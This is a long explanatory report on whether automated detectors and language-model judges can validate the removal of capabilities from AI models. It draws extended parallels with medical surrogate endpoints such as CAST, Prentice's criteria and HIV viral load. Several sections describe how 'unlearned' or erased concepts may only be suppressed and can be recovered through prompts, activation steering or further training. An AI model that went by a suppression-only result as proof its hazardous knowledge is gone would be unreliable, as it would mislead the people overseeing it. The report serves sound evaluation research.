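# Automated classifier judges as surrogate endpoints for capability removal

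## What does it mean to say that a capability has been removed?

Capability removal means changing an AI model so that it can no longer reproduce some knowledge, perform some skill or depict some visual concept. Developers may do this because a person wants their data deleted, an artist objects to a model that imitates them, or a safety team doesn't want a model to know things that would help an attacker. It is usually called unlearning in language models and concept erasure in image generators. Nobody can look up whether a concept is still inside a model, so developers mostly run the edited model and have a second program search its outputs for the concept.

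Suppose a company wants to publish an image generator that cannot produce nudity. It edits the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model does), writes 1,000 test prompts, generates one image from each, and runs a nudity detector on the images. The detector flags none of them, so the company reports that it has erased the concept.

The detector flagged none of the 1,000 images, but the company's report makes a broader claim about the model, covering prompts that nobody tried and users who can do more than type prompts. Published work makes the same inference. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced ESD, an erasure method that later papers still use as a baseline, and said that it "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". The paper's main experiments count detector flags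 on images from 4,703 prompts, classifier labels on 500 images per object class, and, for artistic styles, ratings by 13 people. None of these measures what somebody with the weights could do. The claim is fine if it means only that ESD leaves no filter to switch off, unlike the first version of Stable Diffusion, the open image generator edited in the paper, which came with a separate safety filter that any user could disable. Showing that a user with the weights could not get the concept back would require a different kind of evidence.

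### How developers make a model forget

Unlearning starts by splitting the training data $D$ in two. The forget set $F$ holds the data whose influence should go, and the retain set $R$ holds everything else. In practice developers often use a sample that stands in for each. Most methods for language models then train the model a little further on a sum of two losses, which Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, write as

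$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; F) + \gamma\, \ell_r(\theta; R).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\ell_f$ rewards forgetting on $F$, $\ell_r$ rewards unchanged performance on $R$, and $\gamma$ is the importance the developer gives to $\ell_r$ relative to $\ell_f$.

A typical example is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. On forget texts, RMU pushes the activations at one layer (the numbers it passes to the next layer) toward a fixed random vector. On retain texts, it keeps them close to their original values. The training loss falls as the activations on forget texts approach the random vector, and it falls by the same amount whether or not the knowledge survives elsewhere in the weights. Li and colleagues write that, because they update only three layers, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more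 than unlearns it".

Concept erasure usually has no forget set at all, because nobody has a list of the training images that taught a model what nudity looks like. ESD needs only the concept's name. A diffusion model, the kind of image generator in question, starts from random noise and repeatedly predicts which noise to subtract. Write $\epsilon^*(x_t, c)$ for the original model's prediction on a half-finished image $x_t$ given the text $c$, and $\epsilon^*(x_t)$ for its prediction with no text. The difference between them is the direction in which the word $c$ pulls the image. ESD trains the edited model, when it receives $c$, to predict

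$$\epsilon^*(x_t) - \eta\,[\epsilon^*(x_t, c) - \epsilon^*(x_t)],$$

so that naming the concept now pushes the image away from it, with strength $\eta$.

Another family of methods redirects the concept to a harmless "anchor", for example "naked" to "clothed". In *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) find the smallest change to a layer's weights that makes the target's text features exactly match the anchor's. "Zero-residual" means that no mismatch remains between those features on the prompts used for the edit. The result is mathematically exact, but it covers only text features in one layer at a time, which is quite far from the claim about images that the company in the example wants to make.

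### The judges

A classifier judge is any automated detector or language model that labels each output as containing the target concept or not. In image work it is usually a trained detector, and the standard one for nudity is NudeNet. According to PyPI's *NudeNet* page, the software returns a list of detections for an image, each with a label (an exposed belly, a face), a confidence score and a box showing where it is. To turn that list into a verdict, researchers choose which labels count and how high the score must be, and their choices differ. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) counts an image as nude if any exposed body part scores above 0.45. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.7 and counts four labels, so the same image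 can count as nude in one paper but not in the other.

Similar choices arise for other concepts. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* counts a church as present only if ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier, ranks "church" first among its labels, but counts an artist's style as present if the artist appears anywhere in a style classifier's top ten. For five other objects, a vision-language model judges the image by answering a yes/no question about it.

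For text, researchers long relied on ROUGE-L, a score for how many words two strings share in the same order. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) describes two ways in which it misleads. A model that outputs gibberish shares few words with the forgotten answer and so appears to have forgotten it, and a model that paraphrases the answer leaks the same fact with few shared words. The common remedy is a second language model that grades each output against a rubric, and the rubrics vary a lot:

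- *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) has the judge decide, yes or no, whether the unlearned model answered correctly.
- *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* has it give two decimal scores, for how natural the text is and how far its meaning lies from the forgotten answer.
- Wang and colleagues have it sort reasoning traces, the working that some models write out before answering, into four categories: irrelevant content, added relevant knowledge, correct elimination of a wrong option, and support for the right answer. Only irrelevant content passes.

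A model could pass the yes/no test on its final answers but fail the four-way test on its working, so anyone reporting zero leaks has to specify which text the judge classified.

Two benchmarks, TOFU and WMDP, come up constantly in the language-model literature. For TOFU, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, trained models on them, and set the task of forgetting 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security in its published version. It involves no judge, because the scoring program takes whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability as its answer. The result is an accuracy, and a model that knows nothing should score about 25% by chance.

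### Four things "removed" can mean

Let $Z$ be the unlearning intervention, that is, the particular edit a developer makes, and $M_Z$ the model that results. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be its outputs on the test prompts, and let $J(x) = 1$ if the judge flags output $x$ and 0 otherwise. The judge's detection rate is then

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(x_i).$$

In the company's case, $n = 1000$ and $S = 0$. Let $T$ be the true endpoint, the outcome that matters. Here, it is what a person with a stated level of access and effort can still get from the model.

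The letter $S$ is for surrogate. In clinical trials, a surrogate endpoint is a cheap measurement that stands in for an outcome such as survival, and medicine has had formal criteria for accepting one since the statistician Ross Prentice proposed them in 1989, as *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026) recounts. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, carries the arrangement of intervention, surrogate and outcome over to software built on language models (his own $T$ is the treatment, not the outcome). He points out that checking a judge against human labels, output by output, does not establish that an improvement in the judged score predicts an improvement for users. The same gap opens between $S$ and $T$ in unlearning, and it is harder to think about there because people who say "removed" have at least four different $T$s in mind:

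1. The concept is absent from the tested outputs. The endpoint $T_{\text{out}}$ is the share of those $n$ outputs that really contain it, whatever the judge decided.
2. No prompt brings the concept out. $T_{\text{prompt}}$ is the highest rate at which any permitted prompt produces it.
3. A stated amount of further training does not restore it. $T_{\text{train}}$ is the rate at which the concept appears after $k$ steps of training on some data $D'$.
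4. The model is indistinguishable from one that never learned the concept. $T_{\text{ref}}$ is the distance between the two.

$S$ differs from $T_{\text{out}}$ only because of the judge's mistakes, which depend on its sensitivity (the share of outputs with the concept that it flags) and its specificity (the share without the concept that it passes). With a perfect judge, the company would know that $T_{\text{out}} = 0$. This amounts to suppression, meaning that the concept does not appear under the tested prompts, whether or not the model could still produce it. Maini and colleagues raise this concern for language models. A model may decline every question about a person, in which case its answers don't show whether it retains the facts. The survey *SoK* (2025) sorts methods by whether they aim at removal or only at suppression, and treats suppression as the more practical goal because full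 and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee.

Testing more prompts helps, but the result still covers only the prompts tested. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) asks the model each question in several paraphrases, some preceded by related questions and answers, and claims that a low judge score "certifies" that no paraphrase recovered the content. Judge errors aside, this is true of the paraphrases tested. The paper's claim about the combined score is more careful, covering only the light attacks "among those considered". $T_{\text{prompt}}$ is a maximum, so it can be high even when the average over a sample of prompts is zero.

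This is still the endpoint that matters for a model behind a company's own interface, where users can only send text and read the replies. Li and colleagues argue for unlearning on the grounds that a user may get past the model's refusals, but the model will have no hazardous knowledge left to give. However, a prompt can itself supply the knowledge, which *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) discusses as "ununlearning". If a user pastes in a chapter on the forgotten subject, a capable model will reason from the chapter, and it seems wrong to blame the edit for that. The "no prompt" standard therefore needs a limit on what the prompt may supply.

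Some people have more access than this and can read or change a model's activations, its internal numbers while it runs, without changing the weights. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) audit image generators this way in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* They add fixed directions, taken from the original model, to the edited model's activations and check whether the concept comes back under unchanged prompts. A developer could be right that no prompt brings the concept back and still fail such an audit. Access to weights goes further, since whoever has them can both read the activations and train the model more.

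$T_{\text{train}}$ means very little unless the developer states the number of training steps and the data. Nearly any model will learn nearly anything given enough examples, so the claim that training does not restore a capability will be true for some training budget and false for a larger one. It also helps to know how fast a model that never had the knowledge would learn it from the same training. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) includes this comparison in its tests.

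The comparison with a model that never learned the material has the cleanest mathematics. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define it as follows. Training involves randomness, so training on $R$ gives a distribution over possible models, $\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$. Unlearning also gives a distribution, $\mathcal{L}(\Theta')$. Unlearning is exact if the two are equal, and approximate with tolerance $\tau$ if

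$$T_{\text{ref}} = \text{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

for some chosen measure of distance, which can compare either weights or behavior. Yoon and colleagues argue that only this deserves the name "unlearning", and that most of what language-model papers call unlearning is suppression, editing or trained refusal. On their account even WMDP measures suppression, since its questions do not correspond to any defined set of training data.

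Their definition works well for TOFU, where the authors are fictitious and training a model without them takes little compute. It is harder to apply to the company's generator. *TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal reference for an image generator as a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data, but somebody has to decide which data are unwanted. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Spiderman. A developer could leave out every copyrighted picture of him it can find and still have to decide whether to include photographs of people in Halloween costumes. The same question arises for nudity in classical sculpture and medical illustration.

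The four claims get stronger roughly as they require more of the model's internals, but a stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones. In another of Bogen and colleagues' examples, a model that never saw a particular phone number can still produce it because it has learned what phone numbers look like. So $T_{\text{ref}}$ can be exactly zero while some prompt still brings out the forbidden output. Yoon and colleagues point out that a retrained language model will often give partly correct answers to questions about the forgotten data, so a model that refuses all those questions scores lower than the reference and is, by this standard, further from having unlearned. Similarly, if a generator trained without nude images would still trigger the company's detector five times in 1,000, through false alarms or what it can infer from pictures of people in swimwear, then a count of zero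 is mild evidence against equivalence.

The endpoint a developer should care about depends on why it made the edit and who will get the model. A privacy regulator enforcing a deletion request may care about $T_{\text{ref}}$ and little about outputs. A company that keeps its model on its own servers needs $T_{\text{prompt}}$ to be low. The company in the example plans to publish its weights, so it needs to know $T_{\text{train}}$ for a training budget that it would have to specify.

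## How does medicine validate a surrogate endpoint?

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. By the 1980s, cardiologists had drugs that suppressed these extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the natural expectation that the drugs would save lives. It selected patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress and randomly assigned them to receive either the drug or a placebo.

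The medical digest Journal Watch (1991) reported that 63 of the 755 patients (8.3%) on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 (3.5%) on placebo. Arrhythmia alone killed 43 people on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other easy measurements did not reveal the danger either, because fainting, heart failure, new heart attacks and other non-fatal events were about equally common in the two groups. The investigators stopped both drugs but could not explain why they increased deaths.

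The drugs did suppress extra beats, and a more accurate heart recording would only have confirmed it. The mistake was to infer fewer deaths from fewer extra beats. Let $Z = 1$ for patients on the drug and $Z = 0$ for those on placebo, with $S$ and $T$ for the surrogate and the true endpoint as before. Cardiologists knew that $Z$ improved $S$ and that a good $S$ went with a good $T$. They concluded that $Z$ would improve $T$, which doesn't follow. Statisticians have spent more than three decades working out what else one must know to draw that conclusion.

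### Prentice's definition

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, wanted a stricter use of the word "surrogate" than his colleagues, some of whom applied it to any convenient measurement that correlates well with the outcome. On his definition, $S$ is a surrogate for $T$ if a test of whether the treatment affects $S$ is also a valid test of whether it affects $T$. In symbols, with $f(S \mid Z)$ for the distribution of $S$ among people on treatment $Z$,

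$$f(S \mid Z) = f(S) \iff f(T \mid Z) = f(T).$$

Under this definition, the treatment affects the surrogate if and only if it affects the true endpoint, but the two effects need not be similar in size.

Nobody can check this equivalence directly without measuring $T$, so Prentice also gave operational criteria. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, write them as four conditions:

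$$f(T \mid Z) \neq f(T), \qquad f(S \mid Z) \neq f(S), \qquad f(T \mid S) \neq f(T), \qquad f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S).$$

The three inequalities mean that the treatment affects the true endpoint, that it affects the surrogate, and that the surrogate predicts the true endpoint. The equality is much more demanding. It requires $T$ to be independent of $Z$ given $S$, so once we know a patient's $S$, knowing which treatment they got tells us nothing more about their prospects. Prentice says the surrogate must "capture" the relationship between treatment and outcome, so this report calls the equality the capture condition.

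To see why it helps, average over the possible values of the surrogate:

$$f(T \mid Z) = \int f(T \mid S, Z)\, f(S \mid Z)\, dS = \int f(T \mid S)\, f(S \mid Z)\, dS.$$

The second step uses the capture condition, which leaves $Z$ only in $f(S \mid Z)$. If the treatment does not change the surrogate $S$, then $Z$ drops out and the treatment cannot change the true endpoint $T$.

The reverse inference, from an effect on $S$ to an effect on $T$, is safe when $S$ has two values and predicts $T$. With three values it can fail, and Buyse and Molenberghs give an artificial dataset in which it does. Patients with low, middle and high values of $S$ have event rates of 20%, 50% and 80% whichever treatment they get, so the capture condition holds. Of 500 untreated patients, 50 are low, 300 middle and 150 high. Of 500 treated patients, 150 are low, 100 middle and 250 high. The treatment has clearly changed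 $S$, but it has moved patients out of the middle in both directions, so each group has 280 events and there is no effect on $T$. Prentice knew that effects could cancel exactly in this way and excluded such cases by assumption. He thought the assumption would usually be harmless, but wanted anyone relying on it to justify it.

Prentice illustrated the capture condition with breast cancer screening, where colleagues hoped to count advanced cancers instead of waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without an advanced cancer have almost no risk of dying from the disease, but narrow enough that women with one face the same risk whether or not they attended screening. These requirements conflict because a broader category includes cancers at different stages, and screening may change the mix. Someone deciding what a detector should count as nudity has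 a similar problem, but has no death records to check the definition against.

A surrogate is also valid only for particular treatments. Prentice notes that blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but is unlikely to do so for drugs that lower cholesterol. A treatment that affects the outcome other than through the surrogate violates the capture condition, and any new treatment may do this. So the claim "$S$ is a valid surrogate for $T$" is incomplete until it specifies a range of treatments $Z$.

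### What a single trial can show

If a trial has measured both endpoints, researchers can check the three inequalities with ordinary significance tests, because each requires them to find an effect. But the capture condition requires them to show that there is no effect, and a test may fail to find an effect because the trial had too few patients.

Buyse and Molenberghs illustrate this with a trial of interferon-alpha in 190 people with macular degeneration, an eye disease that gradually destroys vision. The true endpoint $T$ was the loss of at least three lines on an eye chart after a year, and the candidate surrogate $S$ was the loss of at least two lines after six months. Interferon turned out to be harmful, roughly doubling the odds of both kinds of loss (odds ratios of 1.93 for $T$ and 2.01 for $S$). Patients who had lost at least two lines at six months had about 19 times the odds of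 having lost at least three at a year. All three inequalities therefore held. After adjustment for $S$, the effect of interferon on $T$ was no longer significant ($P = 0.34$).

Although the adjusted effect was not significant, the odds ratio was still 1.44, so the best estimate was that interferon did a good deal of harm beyond what showed up at six months. This part of the check is also easier to pass with less data, because a smaller trial makes the adjusted effect less significant. A non-significant result is therefore only weak evidence that the surrogate captured the effect, although a significant one can disqualify the surrogate.

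Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed estimating how much of the effect the surrogate accounts for. Let $\beta$ be the effect of treatment on $T$, and let $\beta_S$ be the effect that remains after adjustment for $S$. The proportion explained is

$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}.$$

One example is a trial of the cholesterol-lowering drug cholestyramine in 3,806 middle-aged men. The drug lowered the log odds of a heart attack or death from heart disease by 0.261. After adjusting for cholesterol levels, the reduction was 0.131. The proportion of the effect explained is therefore $PE = 1 - 0.131/0.261 \approx 0.50$, so lower cholesterol seems to explain half the benefit, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 591%.

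We should expect an interval like that from a typical trial. The unadjusted effect of cholestyramine was only about twice its standard error. Freedman and colleagues calculated that a trial with this ratio has about a 39% chance of showing that a surrogate explains at least half of the effect, even if the surrogate explains all of it. The chance rises to 92% if the effect is four times its standard error. Even with an effect eight times its standard error, a trial has only a 73% chance of showing that a perfect surrogate explains at least three quarters of the effect. Buyse and Molenberghs point out that people who had estimated the effect on the true endpoint that precisely would have little need for a surrogate.

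There is a conceptual problem as well, which more data wouldn't cure. For continuous endpoints in standardized units, let $\alpha$ be the effect of treatment on $S$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between $S$ and $T$ among people on the same treatment. Buyse and Molenberghs derive

$$PE = \rho\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

$PE$ mixes how well $S$ tracks $T$ from person to person with how strongly the treatment affects each of them. If $\rho = 0.5$ and the treatment moves $S$ twice as much as $T$, then $PE = 1$, and a mediocre predictor of the outcome appears to explain the whole effect. If the treatment moves $S$ three times as much as $T$ at the same correlation, $PE = 1.5$, which makes no sense as a proportion. If the correlation is perfect but the treatment moves $S$ half as much as $T$, $PE$ is only 0.5.

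Buyse and Molenberghs therefore suggest separately reporting the association between $S$ and $T$ after adjustment for treatment, and the relative effect, $RE = \beta/\alpha$, which is the change in $T$ to expect per unit of change in $S$. In the interferon trial, the adjusted association was strong, with an odds ratio of 18.5 and a confidence interval from 8.9 to 38.8. The relative effect of 0.94 looks excellent, but its confidence interval ran from 0.20 to 3.15. The trial's 190 patients were more than enough to show that people who lose some vision early tend to lose more later, but far too few to predict a drug's effect on late loss from its effect on early loss.

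### Many trials instead of one

One trial gives one value of $\alpha$ and one of $\beta$. To use their ratio for the next drug, a researcher has to assume that it carries over, and no quantity of patients within the first trial can test that. The remedy is to collect many trials that measured both endpoints. For patient $j$ in trial $i$, write

$$S_{ij} = \mu_{Si} + \alpha_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Sij}, \qquad T_{ij} = \mu_{Ti} + \beta_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Tij},$$

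where the $\mu$ terms are the averages without treatment and the $\varepsilon$ terms are the differences between individual patients. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe the two measures that Buyse and several co-authors built on this kind of model in 2000.

Individual-level surrogacy concerns the relationship between $S$ and $T$ within a trial. Ideally, $S$ would account for the effect of $Z$ on $T$, but the usual statistic, $R^2_{\text{indiv}}$, measures a weaker relationship. It is the squared correlation between $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$, so it measures how well the surrogate separates patients with good and bad outcomes after adjusting for treatment. Trial-level surrogacy concerns whether effects on the surrogate predict effects on the true endpoint across many interventions. In its simplest form, $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ is the share of the variation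 in $\beta_i$ explained by a linear regression on $\alpha_i$.

A marker can predict which patients live longer even when drugs' effects on the marker don't predict their effects on mortality at all. For example, suppose four drugs lower a blood marker by 10, 20, 30 and 40 points. If they lower mortality by 1, 2, 3 and 4 percentage points, then $R^2_{\text{trial}} = 1$. If they lower it by 3, 1, 4 and 2 points, then $R^2_{\text{trial}} = 0$, even though every drug improved both endpoints and patients with less of the marker may well have lived longer in every trial. In that second case, a doctor could still use the marker to tell a patient how they are doing, but a drug company could not use it to choose between drugs.

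Weir and Taylor quote guidance for the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence that warns against relying on patient-level association alone. The distinction between patient-level and trial-level association also matters for classifier judges, where each "trial" would compare one edited model with its original.

How high must $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ be? Weir and Taylor report that some people have proposed fixed cut-offs, but they think that context should matter too. The surrogate threshold effect gives a more practical answer. It is the smallest effect on $S$ from which one can conclude that there is also an effect on $T$. Say that past trials give the prediction

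$$\hat\beta = 0.5\,\alpha - 0.05,$$

with positive numbers for benefit, and that the 95% prediction interval extends 0.15 to either side. (Real intervals get wider away from the middle of the past data.) A new drug with $\alpha = 0.3$ has a predicted benefit of 0.10, but the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.25 and so includes harm. The lower end reaches zero when $0.5\alpha - 0.20 = 0$, so the threshold is $\alpha = 0.4$. If no treatment could ever move the surrogate by that much, then no result on the surrogate would be enough, however impressive it looked on its own scale.

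Researchers can also test the predictions directly. Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015) do this in *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*. They hide one trial's result on the true endpoint, predict it from that trial's effect on the surrogate and the data from all the other trials, and check whether the real result falls inside the predicted interval. They repeat this for each trial. The test is close to predicting a new drug's effect on the true endpoint from its effect on the surrogate, provided the new drug resembles the old ones.

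Progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the disease getting worse, is a common surrogate in cancer trials. According to the Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025), it predicts overall survival very well in advanced colorectal cancer but shows little validity in breast cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug bevacizumab for breast cancer based on that surrogate, then withdrew the approval after further trials found no effect on survival.

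### Patients who would have responded anyway

Adjusting for $S$ can make the comparison between drug and placebo misleading. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start of a trial, but researchers measure the surrogate afterwards. If they compare only the patients whose extra heartbeats stopped, the placebo patients are people who improved without the drug, and their hearts are probably healthier than most. The drug patients include people whose extra heartbeats would have continued without it. If more of the drug patients then die, it might be because of the drug or because they were sicker to begin with.

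Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a way around this in 2002. In their framework, each patient has two potential surrogate values, $S(0)$ without treatment and $S(1)$ with it, and two potential outcomes, $T(0)$ and $T(1)$. They group patients by the pair $(S(0), S(1))$ and call these groups principal strata. Treatment cannot change a patient's stratum, just as it cannot change their age, so comparing drug with placebo within a stratum is still fair.

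For $S$ to be what they call a principal surrogate, treatment must have no effect on $T$ among the people whose surrogate it doesn't change:

$$f\big(T(1) \mid S(0) = S(1) = s\big) = f\big(T(0) \mid S(0) = S(1) = s\big) \quad \text{for every } s.$$

*Hard, harder, hardest* adds that one also hopes to see an effect on $T$ among the people whose surrogate does change. A measurement could otherwise satisfy the equation even if the treatment had no effect on $T$ in anyone.

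Each patient gets only one of the two treatments, so nobody observes both $S(0)$ and $S(1)$ for the same patient. Researchers have to infer each patient's stratum using assumptions that they can't fully test with the trial's data. *Statistical evaluation of surrogate endpoints* (Ensor, Lee and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 88 methodological papers and concluded that causal methods such as this one may be the most appropriate in theory, but that methods that pool many trials were ahead in practice because they are easier to compute and interpret. Observing both values is easier for evaluators of AI models, who can run the original and the edited model on the same prompt.

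A common cause of $S$ and $T$ can make the capture condition misleading even when a trial is large enough to test it perfectly. Let $U$ be a patient's underlying health, let $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ be random noise, and let all three be independent, with the same normal distribution around zero. Higher values of $S$ and $T$ are better. Suppose that

$$S = Z + U + \varepsilon, \qquad T = \tfrac{1}{2} Z + U + \eta.$$

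The surrogate has no influence on the outcome here, and the drug helps by a route of its own. Now adjust for $S$. Somebody who knows $S$ and $Z$ will estimate health as $\tfrac{1}{2}(S - Z)$, because a given surrogate value is less of a sign of good health in a person who had the drug's help in reaching it. The expected outcome is therefore

$$E[T \mid S, Z] = \tfrac{1}{2} Z + \tfrac{1}{2}(S - Z) = \tfrac{1}{2} S.$$

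The formula no longer contains the treatment, and all four of Prentice's conditions hold. But a second drug that only raised $S$ would not help patients.

The analysis can also err in the other direction. If $T = S + U$, the drug's whole benefit passes through the surrogate, but the same calculation gives $E[T \mid S, Z] = \tfrac{3}{2}S - \tfrac{1}{2}Z$. The drug would appear to do harm by some other route, and a researcher might reject a valid surrogate. Adjusting for $U$ would avoid both errors, but only if the researcher knew what to measure.

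### The surrogate paradox

In CAST, the treatment improved the surrogate, and a better surrogate went with a better outcome, yet the treatment made the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Ordinary arithmetic can produce it, as in this invented trial with 1,000 patients in each group, where $S$ is the suppression of extra heartbeats and $T$ is death.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
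|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo, beats suppressed | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Placebo, beats not suppressed | 600 | 90 | 15% |
| Drug, beats suppressed | 900 | 117 | 13% |
| Drug, beats not suppressed | 100 | 23 | 23% |

The drug raises the share of patients with suppressed beats from 40% to 90%. Within each group, patients with suppressed beats are ten percentage points less likely to die. Yet 140 people die on the drug and 110 on placebo.

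A researcher who had only the placebo data and the surrogate result would have predicted 60 deaths on the drug (900 × 5% + 100 × 15%). The other 80 deaths come from a toxic effect that adds eight percentage points to everyone's risk. This effect is unrelated to heartbeats, so it does not change $S$.

A separate toxic effect is one of three explanations for the paradox that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele discussed in 2013. Another is a common cause. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, give a pair of equations for this, where $X$ is a trait that half of all patients have:

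$$S = Z + kX + \varepsilon_S, \qquad T = -Z + kX + \varepsilon_T.$$

Treatment raises $S$ by one unit and lowers $T$ by one unit in every patient. With half the patients on treatment and noise of variance one, the correlation between $S$ and $T$ is $(k^2 - 1)/(k^2 + 5)$, which is 0.94 at $k = 10$ and approaches 1 as $k$ grows. Treating patients to maximize $S$ would therefore harm all of them, even when $S$ and $T$ are almost perfectly correlated.

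VanderWeele's remaining explanation is that the treatment may change the surrogate in the wrong people. Suppose that, among 100 patients, the treatment turns a bad $S$ into a good one in 60 whose survival doesn't depend on $S$, and a good $S$ into a bad one in ten whose survival does. A net 50 more patients then have a good surrogate, but ten die of the treatment, even though a good surrogate never hurts anyone and the treatment has no other effects.

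No single-trial criterion fully protects against the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* notes that the risk remains even when a surrogate passes validation by either of the two main families of methods, which model how the surrogate $S$ affects the true endpoint $T$ or relate the treatment's effect on $S$ to its effect on $T$.

### What regulators and journals require

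The FDA distinguishes between "validated" surrogates, which can support ordinary approval, and surrogates that are "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. A company can use the second kind to get accelerated approval for a drug against a serious disease, but it must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA can withdraw the approval if that trial fails to confirm it.

The standard for validating new surrogates has become demanding. The FDA's formal qualification program requires evidence across several randomized trials that treatment effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome. Bone mineral density qualified as a surrogate for osteoporosis trials in December 2025, twelve years after the effort to qualify it began, even though trials had already measured it for decades. Older surrogates were accepted more easily. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of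 37 surrogate markers for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the review found no published meta-analysis linking treatment effects on the marker to patient outcomes. Three of the other 15 had consistently strong associations.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* says that the FDA's public list of more than 200 accepted surrogates does not indicate how strong the evidence is for each, and that companies treat inclusion as an endorsement. It also cites the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which the FDA approved in 2021 because it reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The agency's statisticians had found no association in the pivotal trials between changes in amyloid and changes in patients' condition.

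Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) introduced a reporting standard for published trials that use surrogate endpoints in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*. The standard modifies nine items of the general checklist for trial reports and adds two. They developed it because between 20% and 78% of trials, depending on the field and the definition, use a surrogate as the primary outcome, and reports often fail to make this clear. One item covers whether the investigators told participants that the trial would measure a surrogate. Manyara and colleagues found no published report that did this well, so they adapted a passage from a trial protocol.

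The standard doesn't specify how to validate a surrogate, so a trial can comply fully while using a bad one. But it does encourage investigators to collect the true endpoint as a secondary outcome and report the effect on it. This costs more, but it produces the data needed for trial-level validation.

### When the surrogate is a test that finds nothing

Medicine also uses negative test results as surrogates. A judge's count of zero is more like one of these than like a cholesterol level or a number of extra heartbeats, which can go up or down.

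Standard blood tests for HIV count copies of the virus's genetic material and cannot reliably detect fewer than about 20 to 50 copies per millilitre. Modern drugs keep most patients below that limit. A result below the limit is an excellent surrogate for whether a treatment works while the patient takes it, and the FDA approves HIV drugs based on it, but it is nearly useless for telling whether the patient still carries the virus. HIV inserts its genes into the DNA of long-lived immune cells, where they can lie dormant for years. The drugs stop the virus from infecting new cells but do not remove the dormant copies, and most people who stop taking them have detectable virus again within weeks.

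The "Mississippi baby" was born with HIV in 2010, and doctors started treatment about 30 hours after the birth. When the child was around 18 months old, the family stopped coming to the clinic and treatment lapsed. The child returned some months later, and the doctors expected to find plenty of virus, but standard tests detected none. In 2013 researchers presented the case as a probable cure. In July 2014, after the child had spent more than two years without drugs, a routine test detected 16,750 copies of the virus per millilitre of blood.

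While a patient is on the drugs, a test is likely to be negative whether the virus is gone or only suppressed, so the result does little to distinguish the two. Once the drugs are stopped, the virus should return only if it was suppressed. Stopping treatment is a challenge test because it removes whatever might be suppressing the virus and gives it the chance to return. Researchers looking for an HIV cure use planned treatment interruptions for this reason. The Mississippi case also shows that the length of the challenge matters. In most patients the virus returns within weeks of stopping treatment, but the child went longer than that before it came back.

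Multiple myeloma, a cancer of antibody-producing cells in the bone marrow, has a similar surrogate. After treatment, doctors test a marrow sample for minimal residual disease, the few cancer cells that may be left. The tests can typically find one cancer cell among 100,000. An adult's marrow holds very roughly a trillion cells, so a patient just under the detection limit could still have ten million cancerous ones. Many patients also keep taking drugs after the main treatment, and for them a negative result doesn't show whether the cancer is gone or the drugs are containing it.

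The Federation of American Scientists mentions that the FDA convened its cancer drug advisers in 2024 to discuss this endpoint. They voted 12 to 0 that the evidence supported its use for accelerated approval in myeloma. The analyses they reviewed showed a strong association at the individual level, where patients with negative tests do better, and a weaker one at the trial level. A negative marrow test is therefore a "reasonably likely" surrogate. A company can bring a drug to market on it, but still has to follow patients long enough to see whether the cancer returns and how long they live.

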